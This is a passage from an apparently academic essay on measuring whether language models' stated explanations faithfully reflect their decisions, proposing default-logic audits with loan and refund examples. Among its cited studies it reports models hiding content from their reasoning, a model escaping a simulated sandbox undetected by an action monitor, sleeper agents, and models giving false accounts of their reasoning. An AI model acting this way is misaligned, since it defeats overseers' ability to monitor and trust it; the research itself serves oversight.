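- the causal effect of C, which is how much the model's answer depends on C, and
- the explanation-implied effect of C, which is based on the probability that the model's explanation of its answer to x says that C influenced it.

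A model's faithfulness on x is how closely the two agree across all the concepts, and its faithfulness on a set of questions is the average over those questions. Suppose that removing the threat changes the recommendation in most runs, but the explanations almost never mention the threat. Suppose also that every explanation cites the broken kettle, but repairing the kettle doesn't change the recommendation. The model would score very badly. A hint test would catch only the first fault, because it detects influences that the model leaves out, not reasons that it cites but did not use.

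The probabilities describe how a model tends to explain itself over many attempts, so a model could score well overall and still give one customer a false explanation. The method also depends on a good list of concepts, because an influence that nobody listed has no effect on the score.

### Swapping a step inside the network

A model's description of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts calculate more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. An auditor with only the text could not have discovered that this explanation was wrong.

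Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, use the network's internals to test individual steps. Their puzzles are chains of facts about invented names, so the model can't know the answers already. Here is a short one in the same style:

- The mentor of Blen is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Tavik.
- The rival of Osfer is Pellin.
- Who is the rival of Blen's mentor?

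The model should write "Step 1: Grunkum", then "Step 2: Tavik", and answer Tavik. The experimenters also run a second version in which Blen's mentor is Osfer, and save the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it writes "Osfer". Then they return to the original puzzle and replace the activations for "Grunkum" with the saved ones, leaving the visible text unchanged.

If the model uses step 1, it should now answer Pellin. If it still answers Tavik, it got the answer some other way. Any other answer suggests that the swap confused it. Earlier experiments on the internals of written reasoning mostly measured how much performance fell after a swap. Performance could fall either because the model used the step or because the swap confused it, and predicting the exact wrong answer distinguishes these two cases.

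In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, swapping a step produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. Swapping the same numbers into a random position did so only 11.3% of the time, and swapping them in after the model had answered never did. Altering the fact in the puzzle itself, which served as an upper limit, produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. So the content of most written steps did influence the answer. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and had vanished by layer 20 of 36, by which time the model had apparently already processed the step.

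The experimenters also tested text editing on the same puzzles. When they replaced the word "Grunkum" with "Osfer" in the written reasoning and let the model continue, the answer changed as predicted 88.2% of the time. On the same cases, text editing scored 11.4 percentage points higher than swapping. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the swap worked in 14. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two steps, and shrank to 6.6 points for six.

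Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and that its scores are upper bounds. A model may use "Osfer" because it is in the text, even if it would not have used its own step 1. That is plausible, but part of the gap probably comes from the swap itself. Text editing scored higher than the 83% that the experimenters got by altering the fact, so some swaps must fail for technical reasons. One known reason is that when the names differ in length, the swap cuts off part of the saved material.

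Swapping worked only 54.8% of the time overall with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model also solved only 120 of the 250 puzzles in the required format, compared with 224 for the larger model. Two small models from one family are not enough to establish a trend, and looking up names in a list is very different from judging a refund. But the design is good because each swap tests a specific claim about what follows from a step.

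### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Barez and colleagues concluded from the hint tests and similar evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, and they wanted researchers to stop doing so without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava replied that the hint tests support only a weaker conclusion, because an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They argued that a network's computation is spread over billions of operations, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave most of it out.

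To support this, they first reproduced the usual result. They gave three small models from Meta and Google questions with one of three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint. They then used three methods to examine the reasoning that omitted the hint.

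Zaman and Srivastava first sampled many answers to each question and measured how often at least one acknowledged the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b-it acknowledged it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With the other hints, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava infer that limited space explains much of the models' failure to mention the professor's opinion.

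This is the weakest part of their case. A model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint each time has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The rise is therefore consistent with a model that mentions the hint only occasionally, and the flat results for the other hints are consistent with a chance close to zero. A customer gets only one justification, so the chance of a mention in a single attempt matters more to them.

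Their second approach was to run other tests of faithfulness on the same reasoning, with results that depended heavily on the test. The third, causal mediation analysis, separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it. Adding the hint gives x_h and c_h. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

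direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The experimenter measures the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. If the model had settled on the answer because of the hint and the written reasoning had no influence on it, the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and usually smaller with the black squares.

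So reasoning that conceals a hint can help to produce the answer without being an honest account of it. Suppose the threat of a bad review leads the shop's model to describe a small scratch as serious damage, and this description then leads it to recommend a refund. The analysis would clearly show the indirect route from the threat through the text to the refund. But a reader who trusted the text would still be wrong about what the model will do with the next scratched kettle.

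The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation can be useful without matching the computation step for step, and Zaman and Srivastava say that some chains of thought are unfaithful. The remaining question is which omissions matter. An explanation can harmlessly leave out how the network recognises the word "kettle", but if it leaves out the threat that decided the case, it implies that a broken kettle was enough to decide it. An incomplete explanation is unfaithful when the missing consideration would change what a reader expects in other cases, as a hint that reversed the answer would.

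Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger case when they warn against training models to mention hints. A model could learn to report planted hints but nothing else, which would raise its score without making its justifications more reliable.

### Measures that disagree

Zaman and Srivastava's other two tests show how much a verdict on faithfulness depends on the choice of measure. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget the content of a single step and then has it answer the question without any reasoning. If the answer changes for at least one step, the reasoning counts as faithful.

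All the reasoning examined here had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots reclassified up to 60% of it as faithful, and the forgetting test reclassified at least half in every condition. Llama-3-8B did well on the forgetting test and badly on the dots test, partly because the hint often left it with no proper reasoning to replace. gemma-3-4b-it did well on the dots test and badly on the forgetting test, so which model seems more faithful depends on the test.

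The results of the dots test and the forgetting test contradict each other less than they seem to. The dots test measures whether the model needs its written text, while the forgetting test measures whether it relies on the knowledge in that text even when it writes nothing. Researchers can apply the forgetting test only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A model that already knows the answer will tend to fail the dots test and may pass the forgetting test.

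In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap inside five open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal state into many features that researchers treat as concepts. The features active when a model answered directly had a fairly high overlap with those active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

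Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing random ones had almost none. But the degree of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than others picked at random to have an above-average effect. Some of the features that mattered most corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning. The researchers took their measurements at the point where the model gives its answer, so some shared features may simply represent that answer. Removing those features would necessarily lower the answer's probability.

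Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that tests of behaviour measure only self-consistency, and they have shown that different measures give different results on the same data. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, takes the variety of purposes that explanations serve as a sign that no single measure will suit every task.

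Studies also disagree about the effects of training. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But they also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Both could be right if the two studies measured different things and called them both faithfulness. A claim that a model is "80% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

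### Solving problems without written reasoning

All the tests that damage the text rest on the assumption that the model might need it, which is becoming less true. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

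The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so it has no figures for how often models do it unprompted.

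Monitoring a model's actions can't fully replace monitoring its reasoning. The institute told models to escape from the weakest of its simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting the monitor in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs.

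The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this trend to continue. It uses two rough indicators, which are how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, which is what developers are trying to achieve, and also with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that both indicators are imperfect. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to better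 reasoning without a chain of thought, and urges every leading developer to publish its own figures.

This matters less for the shop, because deciding on a refund is much easier than 40 minutes of mathematics. A model could have decided about the kettle without writing anything, so deleting its reasoning may well leave the decision unchanged. The justification could still be true, since the model may have based its decision on the kettle being broken and then reported this accurately. An auditor can test this by changing the stated condition of the kettle and checking whether the decision changes. For easy decisions, auditors therefore learn more from editing the facts than from altering the written reasoning.

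### The relation between the reasons

The tests described so far measure whether a consideration or a step influenced the answer. The kettle justification also includes the claim that one reason takes priority over another. Experimenters have rarely tested claims about how reasons are related, except in some studies of the reasons models give for their choices.

Basu and Chakraborty came fairly close to checking whether the consideration that a model describes as more important is the one that prevails. They wrote artificial reviews in which the evidence pointed one way, and others in which it conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". They then tested three models whose reasoning steps were supposedly decorative. When the evidence conflicted, the rate at which removing a step changed the answer rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18%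 to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that conflict makes models really reason, though removing a step changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers even more often in simple arithmetic, at 43%. The result also fits the point about redundancy, since a single step is more likely to be decisive when there are reasons on both sides.

Removing one consideration at a time can also entirely miss how the considerations are related. Suppose a customer returns a kettle with a faulty lid three days late, in a week when the shop's returns page was down. Assume that the shop gives no refund without a reason, and that lateness outweighs either the lid or the outage alone. The model writes, "The lid is faulty. The request is late, but our returns page was down, so the deadline doesn't count. I recommend a refund." In Horty's terms, the outage excludes the default about lateness. But perhaps the model gave the lateness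 its full weight and treated the outage as an inconvenience that deserved compensation, so that the faulty lid and the outage together outweighed the missed deadline.

| Facts in the request | If the outage cancels the deadline | If the outage is an extra reason for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lid, late, outage | Refund | Refund |
| Faulty lid, late | No refund | No refund |
| Late, outage | No refund | No refund |
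| Faulty lid, outage | Refund | Refund |
| Outage only | No refund | Refund |

The first four rows, which are the original request and the three versions with one fact removed, have the same outcomes under both accounts. An auditor who tested only these would find that each fact in the justification had the influence it should have, and would pass a justification that might be wrong about what the outage did. The outcomes differ only in the last row, where the customer is punctual and nothing is wrong with the kettle.

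## Turning a justification into predictions that can be tested

An auditor can find revealing cases, such as the request with only an outage, by writing the justification as a default theory and working out what the theory implies when the facts change. This takes five steps.

1. Extract the facts that the justification cites, the defaults that link them to the decision, and the claimed relations between the reasons, such as outweighing or undercutting. If the wording allows several readings, write a theory for each.
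2. Compute each theory's proper scenarios and check that they lead to the model's actual decision. If they don't, either the auditor has misread the justification or it is not well formed.
3. Edit one fact in the case and leave the defaults and priorities as they are.
4. Compute the proper scenarios again. If they agree about the decision, that is the prediction. If they disagree, the theory makes no prediction for this case and the auditor needs a different edit.
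5. Give the edited case to the model several times, each time in a new conversation, and compare its decisions with the prediction.

### A loan refusal with two readings

Suppose a lender's model writes, "I recommend refusing this loan. The applicant has a steady income, but she has missed payments on earlier loans, and nobody has verified her payslips." Let M stand for the missed payments, I for the steady income, V for the unverified payslips and A for approving the loan.

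The wording leaves open how the reasons are related. On an outweighing reading, the missed payments are a stronger reason than the income, and the remark about payslips is only a note for the file. On an undercutting reading, the income would have prevailed over the missed payments, but it gives no reason to lend until somebody verifies the payslips. The two readings draw on four defaults:

δ₀ = ⊤ → ¬A
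δ₁ = M → ¬A
δ₂ = I → A
δ₃ = V → Out(δ₂)

The outweighing theory contains δ₀, δ₁ and δ₂, with δ₀ < δ₂ < δ₁. The undercutting theory contains all four, with δ₀ < δ₁ < δ₂.

The model's justification doesn't include δ₀, a weak standing default to refuse. The auditor adds it because lenders don't normally lend without a reason. Without it, the undercutting theory would imply nothing about an applicant with a clean record and unverified payslips. The auditor can test this assumption with an application that has nothing notable for or against it. If the assumption is right, the model should refuse the application.

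When all three facts hold, they trigger every default in the outweighing theory. δ₁ defeats δ₂, but δ₂ still defeats δ₀, because Horty's preliminary definition lets a defeated default defeat a weaker one. The only proper scenario is {δ₁}, so the theory implies refusal. His refined definition gives {δ₀, δ₁} instead, but every prediction below stays the same. In the undercutting theory, V triggers δ₃, which excludes δ₂. That leaves δ₀ and δ₁, which both support refusal, so the only proper scenario is {δ₀, δ₁, δ₃}.

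The next step is to change one fact at a time. If the income is irregular, nothing triggers δ₂ and nothing else supports approval, so both theories imply refusal.

If the applicant has never missed a payment, the theories make different predictions. In the outweighing theory, only δ₀ opposes δ₂, and δ₂ defeats it, so the model should approve. In the undercutting theory, V still excludes δ₂, so nothing opposes δ₀ and the model should refuse.

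The two theories disagree in the opposite direction if somebody has verified the payslips. The outweighing theory gives V no role, so the model should still refuse. In the undercutting theory, nothing now triggers δ₃, so δ₂ is considered again, defeats both δ₀ and δ₁, and leads to approval.

| Application | Outweighing theory: proper scenario | Prediction | Undercutting theory: proper scenario | Prediction |
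|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (M, I, V) | {δ₁} | Refuse | {δ₀, δ₁, δ₃} | Refuse |
| Irregular income (M, V) | {δ₀, δ₁} | Refuse | {δ₀, δ₁, δ₃} | Refuse |
| No missed payments (I, V) | {δ₂} | Approve | {δ₀, δ₃} | Refuse |
| Payslips verified (M, I) | {δ₁} | Refuse | {δ₂} | Approve |

The difference matters to the applicant because asking her employer to confirm her payslips can get her the loan on the undercutting reading but won't help on the outweighing reading.

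Both theories imply refusal with or without the income, so editing the income can't show whether the model took it into account here. On the outweighing reading, the income makes a difference only when there are no missed payments. An auditor who wants to confirm that it counted should compare two applicants with clean records, one with a steady income and one without. The theory predicts that the model will approve only the applicant with the steady income.

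### Predicting that nothing will change

On the undercutting reading, replacing the missed payments with a clean record should not change the decision, even though the model cites them. A test that requires the answer to change whenever a cited reason is removed would wrongly count this against the model.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested cited reasons one at a time. They asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match 100 invented clients with financial advisors and to name the three facts about the client that most influenced each choice. They scored a fact's necessity by how often changing it changed the choice, and its sufficiency by how often the model made the same choice when given only that fact about the client. The models' rankings of their three facts correlated only weakly with either score, at about 0.35. Unfaithful explanations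 probably account for part of this weak correlation. But a fact can also score low because its effect depends on other facts, and in that case the model's reasons may imply a low score.

Official rules produce many such cases. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal correctly but mentioned only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will still be refused because it owns the home.

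A refusal can have several independent reasons, each a minimal set of facts that guarantees it. Changing some of the facts can reverse the refusal if and only if they include at least one from every set. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, so changing only the assets is not enough. Arunkumar V applied this condition to seven sets of rules for benefits and computer access. In six of them, when a refusal had several reasons, changing the facts in just one reason left the refusal in place at least 95% of the time.

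In that study, language models explained decisions made by a separate rule system, so an explanation could be wrong about the rules without being unfaithful to the model. But the condition also applies when a model explains its own decision. If M and V are each strong enough to defeat the income reason, neither edit to the loan application will change the decision on its own, but making both will lead to approval.

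The two informative edits therefore have four possible results, and each suggests a different relation between the reasons:

| No missed payments | Payslips verified | Simplest account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Refuse | M outweighs I, and V plays no part |
| Refuse | Approve | V undercuts or outweighs I, which would have prevailed over M |
| Refuse | Refuse | M and V are each enough to defeat I |
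| Approve | Approve | M and V defeat I only together |

The last row is a case of accrual. To represent it, the auditor must add a combined default, M ∧ V → ¬A, and rank it above δ₂. A model that refused everybody would also produce the third row, so the auditor should make both edits together before concluding that either reason counted.

### From sentences to defaults

A person can write out the loan theories in a few minutes, but checking thousands of justifications requires a program to extract the theories. Arunkumar V used a language model to list the facts that each explanation cited, and compared its lists with a human's for 200 explanations. The two lists led to the same verdict 95% of the time. When the verdicts differed, the model's list usually favoured the explanation, so the program was slightly too lenient. This is encouraging, but listing facts is easier than deciding whether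 "but nobody has verified her payslips" describes an undercutter.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its system uses language models in several stages to find the parts of an argument in ordinary text, infer how they are related and draw the result as a graph. But no program can recover a relation that the text leaves open, so the procedure allows several theories for one justification.

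A simpler solution is to restrict the model's wording. Pawar and colleagues tried 13 ways of asking for the three most influential facts. When the models had to choose from a fixed list of names, the researchers' measure of how much the ranking shifted between repeated queries fell from 0.929 to 0.235. A lender could require its model to choose among "outweighs", "cancels" and "adds to" when it relates two reasons. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, so the model should get the same request with every edited application.

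*TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence; Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for a model's reasoning. The record has fields for the claim, its premises, the warrants that connect the premises to the claim, the defeaters, the attacks between arguments, any missing evidence and the verdict. Under the proposal, a system must have such a record before it stores a memory or carries out a plan.

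An auditor could put much of a default theory into these fields, with M, I and V as premises, δ₁ and δ₂ as warrants, and δ₃ as a defeater. The auditor would have to add a ranking of the warrants, which isn't among the main fields Chang and Chang describe, because without one the missed payments and the income just attack each other. Even with a ranking, the verdict would concern only whether the reasons support the claim, but the auditor wants to know whether the model acted on those reasons.

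Still, the proposal's rule that nobody may alter a stored record, and that corrections have to appear as new revisions, would be very useful in an audit. If the auditor stores the theory before running any edits, nobody can quietly revise it to fit the results. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether their records improve decisions. They present *TRACE* as infrastructure that doesn't improve reasoning by itself, and compare it to a flight recorder.

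### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose the undercutting theory predicts approval once somebody verifies the payslips, and the model refuses anyway. Its justification may have been a false report of its reasons, but an auditor should rule out three other explanations before saying so.

The easiest explanation to check is that the answer changed by chance. If a model refuses the same application 80% of the time and approves it otherwise, two identical runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it took a function's parameters, "max" and "min", to be the ends of a range. When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 responses.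 In building test questions from such experiments, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it only if the rate moved by 15 or less. They discarded everything in between. An auditor can't always discard such cases, but should at least report them as undecided.

A mistake in the extraction or the edit can also produce a mismatch. The auditor may have chosen the wrong reading, or the edit may have changed more than one fact. Deleting the sentence about missed payments, for example, leaves the applicant's record unknown, which a cautious lender might hold against her. It is better to write that she has never missed a payment. Pawar and colleagues replaced facts about their clients with contrasting ones for this reason. When they marked facts as unknown instead, the necessity scores were lower, although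 the models' top-ranked facts still scored highest. The model may also misread the edited application. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions under written rules, separates errors in using a rule, judging whether its conditions hold, reading the evidence and combining the results. A model that overlooks the note about verification has made an error in reading the evidence, and the auditor can't infer the model's priorities from that error.

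The model may also have left out a reason. In the advisor experiment, at least one unmentioned fact had a higher necessity score than one of the three cited facts in 57.6% of responses. More reasoning seemed to help. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, an unmentioned fact had a higher sufficiency score than a cited one in 76% of responses, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The auditor can look for an omitted reason by editing facts that the justification doesn't mention, such as the applicant's age or address. These edits won't reveal influences from outside the application. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model's hidden tendencies can shape both its decision and its explanation, so the explanation may sound reasonable but omit what decided the case.

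False reports and omitted reasons are hard to tell apart. For example, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

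A default theory with only the stated principle predicts that the car will go straight on both times, so the explanation fails the test. But the model may still use the principle. If it also had a stronger, unstated default to spare women, both choices would follow, and the principle could still decide cases where that default doesn't apply. The next test should be a dilemma with two men and two women on each path. If the model still prefers to go straight on, it does use the principle, and the explanation left out a stronger reason. If it has no preference, the stated reason was probably false. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the original dilemma, but Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each version, so the auditor should also repeat the original pair.

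### Whether the tests measure only self-consistency

Even if every prediction came true, the justification might not be faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, hold that a faithful explanation has to reflect the process inside the model that produced the answer. Tests that edit the input and compare the outputs don't measure this process. In principle, one part of a network could produce the answers and a separate part the explanations, and the two could still agree in every case tested. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that such tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

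Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely reported that it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school. That method predicts the correct answer to every sum, so as long as the model added correctly, testing it on more sums could not have shown that the report was false.

A logic of reasons doesn't answer this objection, because nothing in a network has to correspond to a proper scenario. But in the loan justification, the model named the considerations that decided the case, rather than a sequence of steps as in the report about addition. That claim has implications for how the model would treat other applicants. Karvonen and colleagues likewise define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and they explicitly exclude the model's internal computation. An explanation of this kind is enough for a lender who wants to know what the model will do with verified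 payslips.

Consistent answers to edited applications are not enough if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models whose consistent answers hide deceptive behaviour. If a model can recognise an edited application as a test, its answers may be poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. Auditors can reduce this risk by making small, realistic edits to real applications, but they can't eliminate it by comparing outputs.

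The claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness also needs a qualification. A model might report its reasons for one refusal accurately, then decide an edited case differently from what those reasons predict because the edit introduced a new reason. For example, if an applicant has several missed payments, the model might treat payslips verified only an hour ago as a sign of fraud. The original report would still be true, but the model would fail a test based on the original theory. A failed prediction is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself prove unfaithfulness.

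Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, depends less on editing. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "payslips" had a large effect on the refusal but hardly any on the explanation, the score would be low. They claim only that CC-SHAP is another measure of self-consistency. It measures only amounts of influence, so it can't show whether "payslips" mattered because V undercut the income or because V was a reason to refuse.

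The available tools for looking inside a model don't yet help much with predicting its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked a strong language model to predict whether particular edits would change another model's behaviour. They gave it three tools for reading the other model's internal activations, but none made its predictions more accurate than they were from the conversation alone. The predicting model was not allowed to alter the activations, so the result doesn't count against methods that intervene inside the network, such as swapping a reasoning step.

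### Different theories that fit the same decisions

Suppose the model refuses the applicant with a clean record and approves the one with verified payslips, exactly as the undercutting theory predicts. The theory could still be wrong. The model may instead treat unverified payslips as a sign of dishonesty, and so as a strong reason to refuse:

δ₄ = V → ¬A, with δ₀ < δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₄ and no δ₃

This suspicion theory and the undercutting theory both lead to approval for applicants with a steady income and verified payslips, and to refusal for everyone else. They give the same result for all eight combinations of M, I and V, so the auditor can't tell them apart without introducing a new fact.

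The auditor could use a guarantor. Let G mean that a relative has guaranteed part of the loan, and let δ₅ be the default G → A. The guarantee should be large enough to win approval when there is nothing else for or against the loan, but too small to outweigh missed payments. The auditor can find a suitable amount by trying several. With such a guarantee, δ₅ ranks above δ₀ but below δ₁ in both theories.

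The two theories make different predictions about an applicant with this guarantee, an irregular income, no missed payments and unverified payslips. In the undercutting theory, V excludes only the default about steady income, so δ₅ defeats δ₀ and the model should approve. In the suspicion theory, δ₄ defeats δ₅ and the model should refuse. The same distinction mattered in the case of April's bribe.

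Some theories remain indistinguishable whatever the auditor adds. We could drop δ₃ and write its exception into the default about income, as I ∧ ¬V → A. If every application states whether somebody has verified the payslips, this version always leads to the same decision as the undercutting theory. The two theories differ only over whether income alone is ever a reason, and we can't tell from the decisions which is right. The difference doesn't matter for predicting loan decisions, so the auditor can choose whichever version is closer to the model's words.

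Tests of faithfulness often assume that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process", a claim *From Plausible to Actionable* quotes from an influential paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. The two loan theories show that the same decisions can come from different reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* disputes the other direction of the claim, because one model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

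The tests are still useful, because the original refusal fits both readings and either informative edit will refute at least one of them. But there are eight combinations of M, I and V, and testing four of them leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of decisions for the other four. An auditor who is allowed to add defaults after seeing the results can fit any of these patterns. So a successful prediction is much better evidence for a theory that the auditor took from the model's own words before testing than for one constructed to match the results.

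### What others have published

The closest precedent is *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022). NLI is natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Sia and colleagues turn a model's explanation of its judgment into a logical relation, use it to rewrite the hypothesis, derive the label that the new hypothesis should get, and check whether the model assigns that label. For example, suppose a model judges that a picture entails "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation is "The dog is an animal". If the explanation is faithful, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl".

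This is the same basic procedure of extracting, deriving, editing and comparing. But the logic has no priorities and no undercutting, and the method assumes that the stated relation is enough to explain the label, which causes trouble when there are several reasons. Suppose a picture shows a cat asleep on a sofa, the hypothesis is "The dog is running outside", and the explanation for the contradiction is that a cat is not a dog. Under the method, replacing "dog" with "cat" should remove the contradiction. The contradiction remains because the cat is asleep indoors, so a good explanation fails the test. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the method works only for this task, and that one model made the predictions while another wrote the explanations.

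Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more general proposal in *Position*, treating faithfulness as one kind of self-consistency. They take a prompt and a chain of thought, then construct a second prompt by changing the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought. A scoring function gives 0 if the stated reasoning explains how the model's behaviour differs between the two prompts, and −1 if it doesn't.

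This proposal works well if the loan model writes that the missed payments were decisive. The auditor gives the applicant a clean record and expects approval. But the proposal doesn't specify how to work out what the reasoning implies when a factor is outweighed, cancelled or redundant. Pres and colleagues suggest that language models can judge whether responses are consistent. Such a judge might well get the loan case right, but it would have to decide whether a factor was outweighed or undercut without showing how it decided. A default theory makes that choice explicit and also gives predictions for the factors that weren't decisive.

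Pres and colleagues also want developers to train models for consistency, but acknowledge that a model could pass such a test in useless ways, such as becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A loan model that refused everyone and gave "I refuse everyone" as its reason would be perfectly consistent. It is also unclear how far such training carries over. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning from which a simulator can predict their answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on more general ones.

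Instead of a logic, one can use another language model to make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues showed five predictor models an answer from the model under study and asked them how it would answer a related question, with and without its explanation. They measured what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

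Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in prediction, but 5–15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. The pairs came from real data and could differ in two features at once, because Mayne and colleagues think that changing a single concept misses how concepts interact. Predictor models can use explanations that are too vague to translate into a formal theory. But when a prediction fails, it is hard to tell which part of the explanation was wrong, whereas with a default theory there is a short list of defaults and priorities to check.

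Two other methods are similar but do not predict decisions on edited cases. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has a model write a structured intermediate result, such as a checklist, before it decides. The experimenters then alter the checklist so that a different decision must follow, and check whether the model's decision changes accordingly. This tests whether the decision depends on the checklist, but the facts of the case stay the same. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, draw on informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. After a model has called a text toxic and listed its reasons, they ask it whether each reason would be enough on its own. If it has called the text harmless, they leave out one reason and ask whether the remaining ones need support. The four models they tested often failed to uphold their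 own reasons. These questions test only what a model says about its reasons, so it could answer them all correctly and still decide the next case on other grounds.

Researchers have already used Horty's logic to build AI systems. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), for example, uses it to design artificial moral agents. But no published faithfulness test appears to derive its predictions from a logic in which reasons outweigh and exclude one another.

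Horty defined proper scenarios and exclusion, and other researchers have published methods for editing inputs, sampling repeatedly and deriving expected answers from an explanation. The new parts are the translation of a model's justification into a default theory, the use of proper scenarios to predict the model's decisions on edited cases, and the loan example with its rival theories. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a real model, so we don't know how often it would reject an accurate justification or accept a false one.

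## Whether models recognise when a reason is defeated

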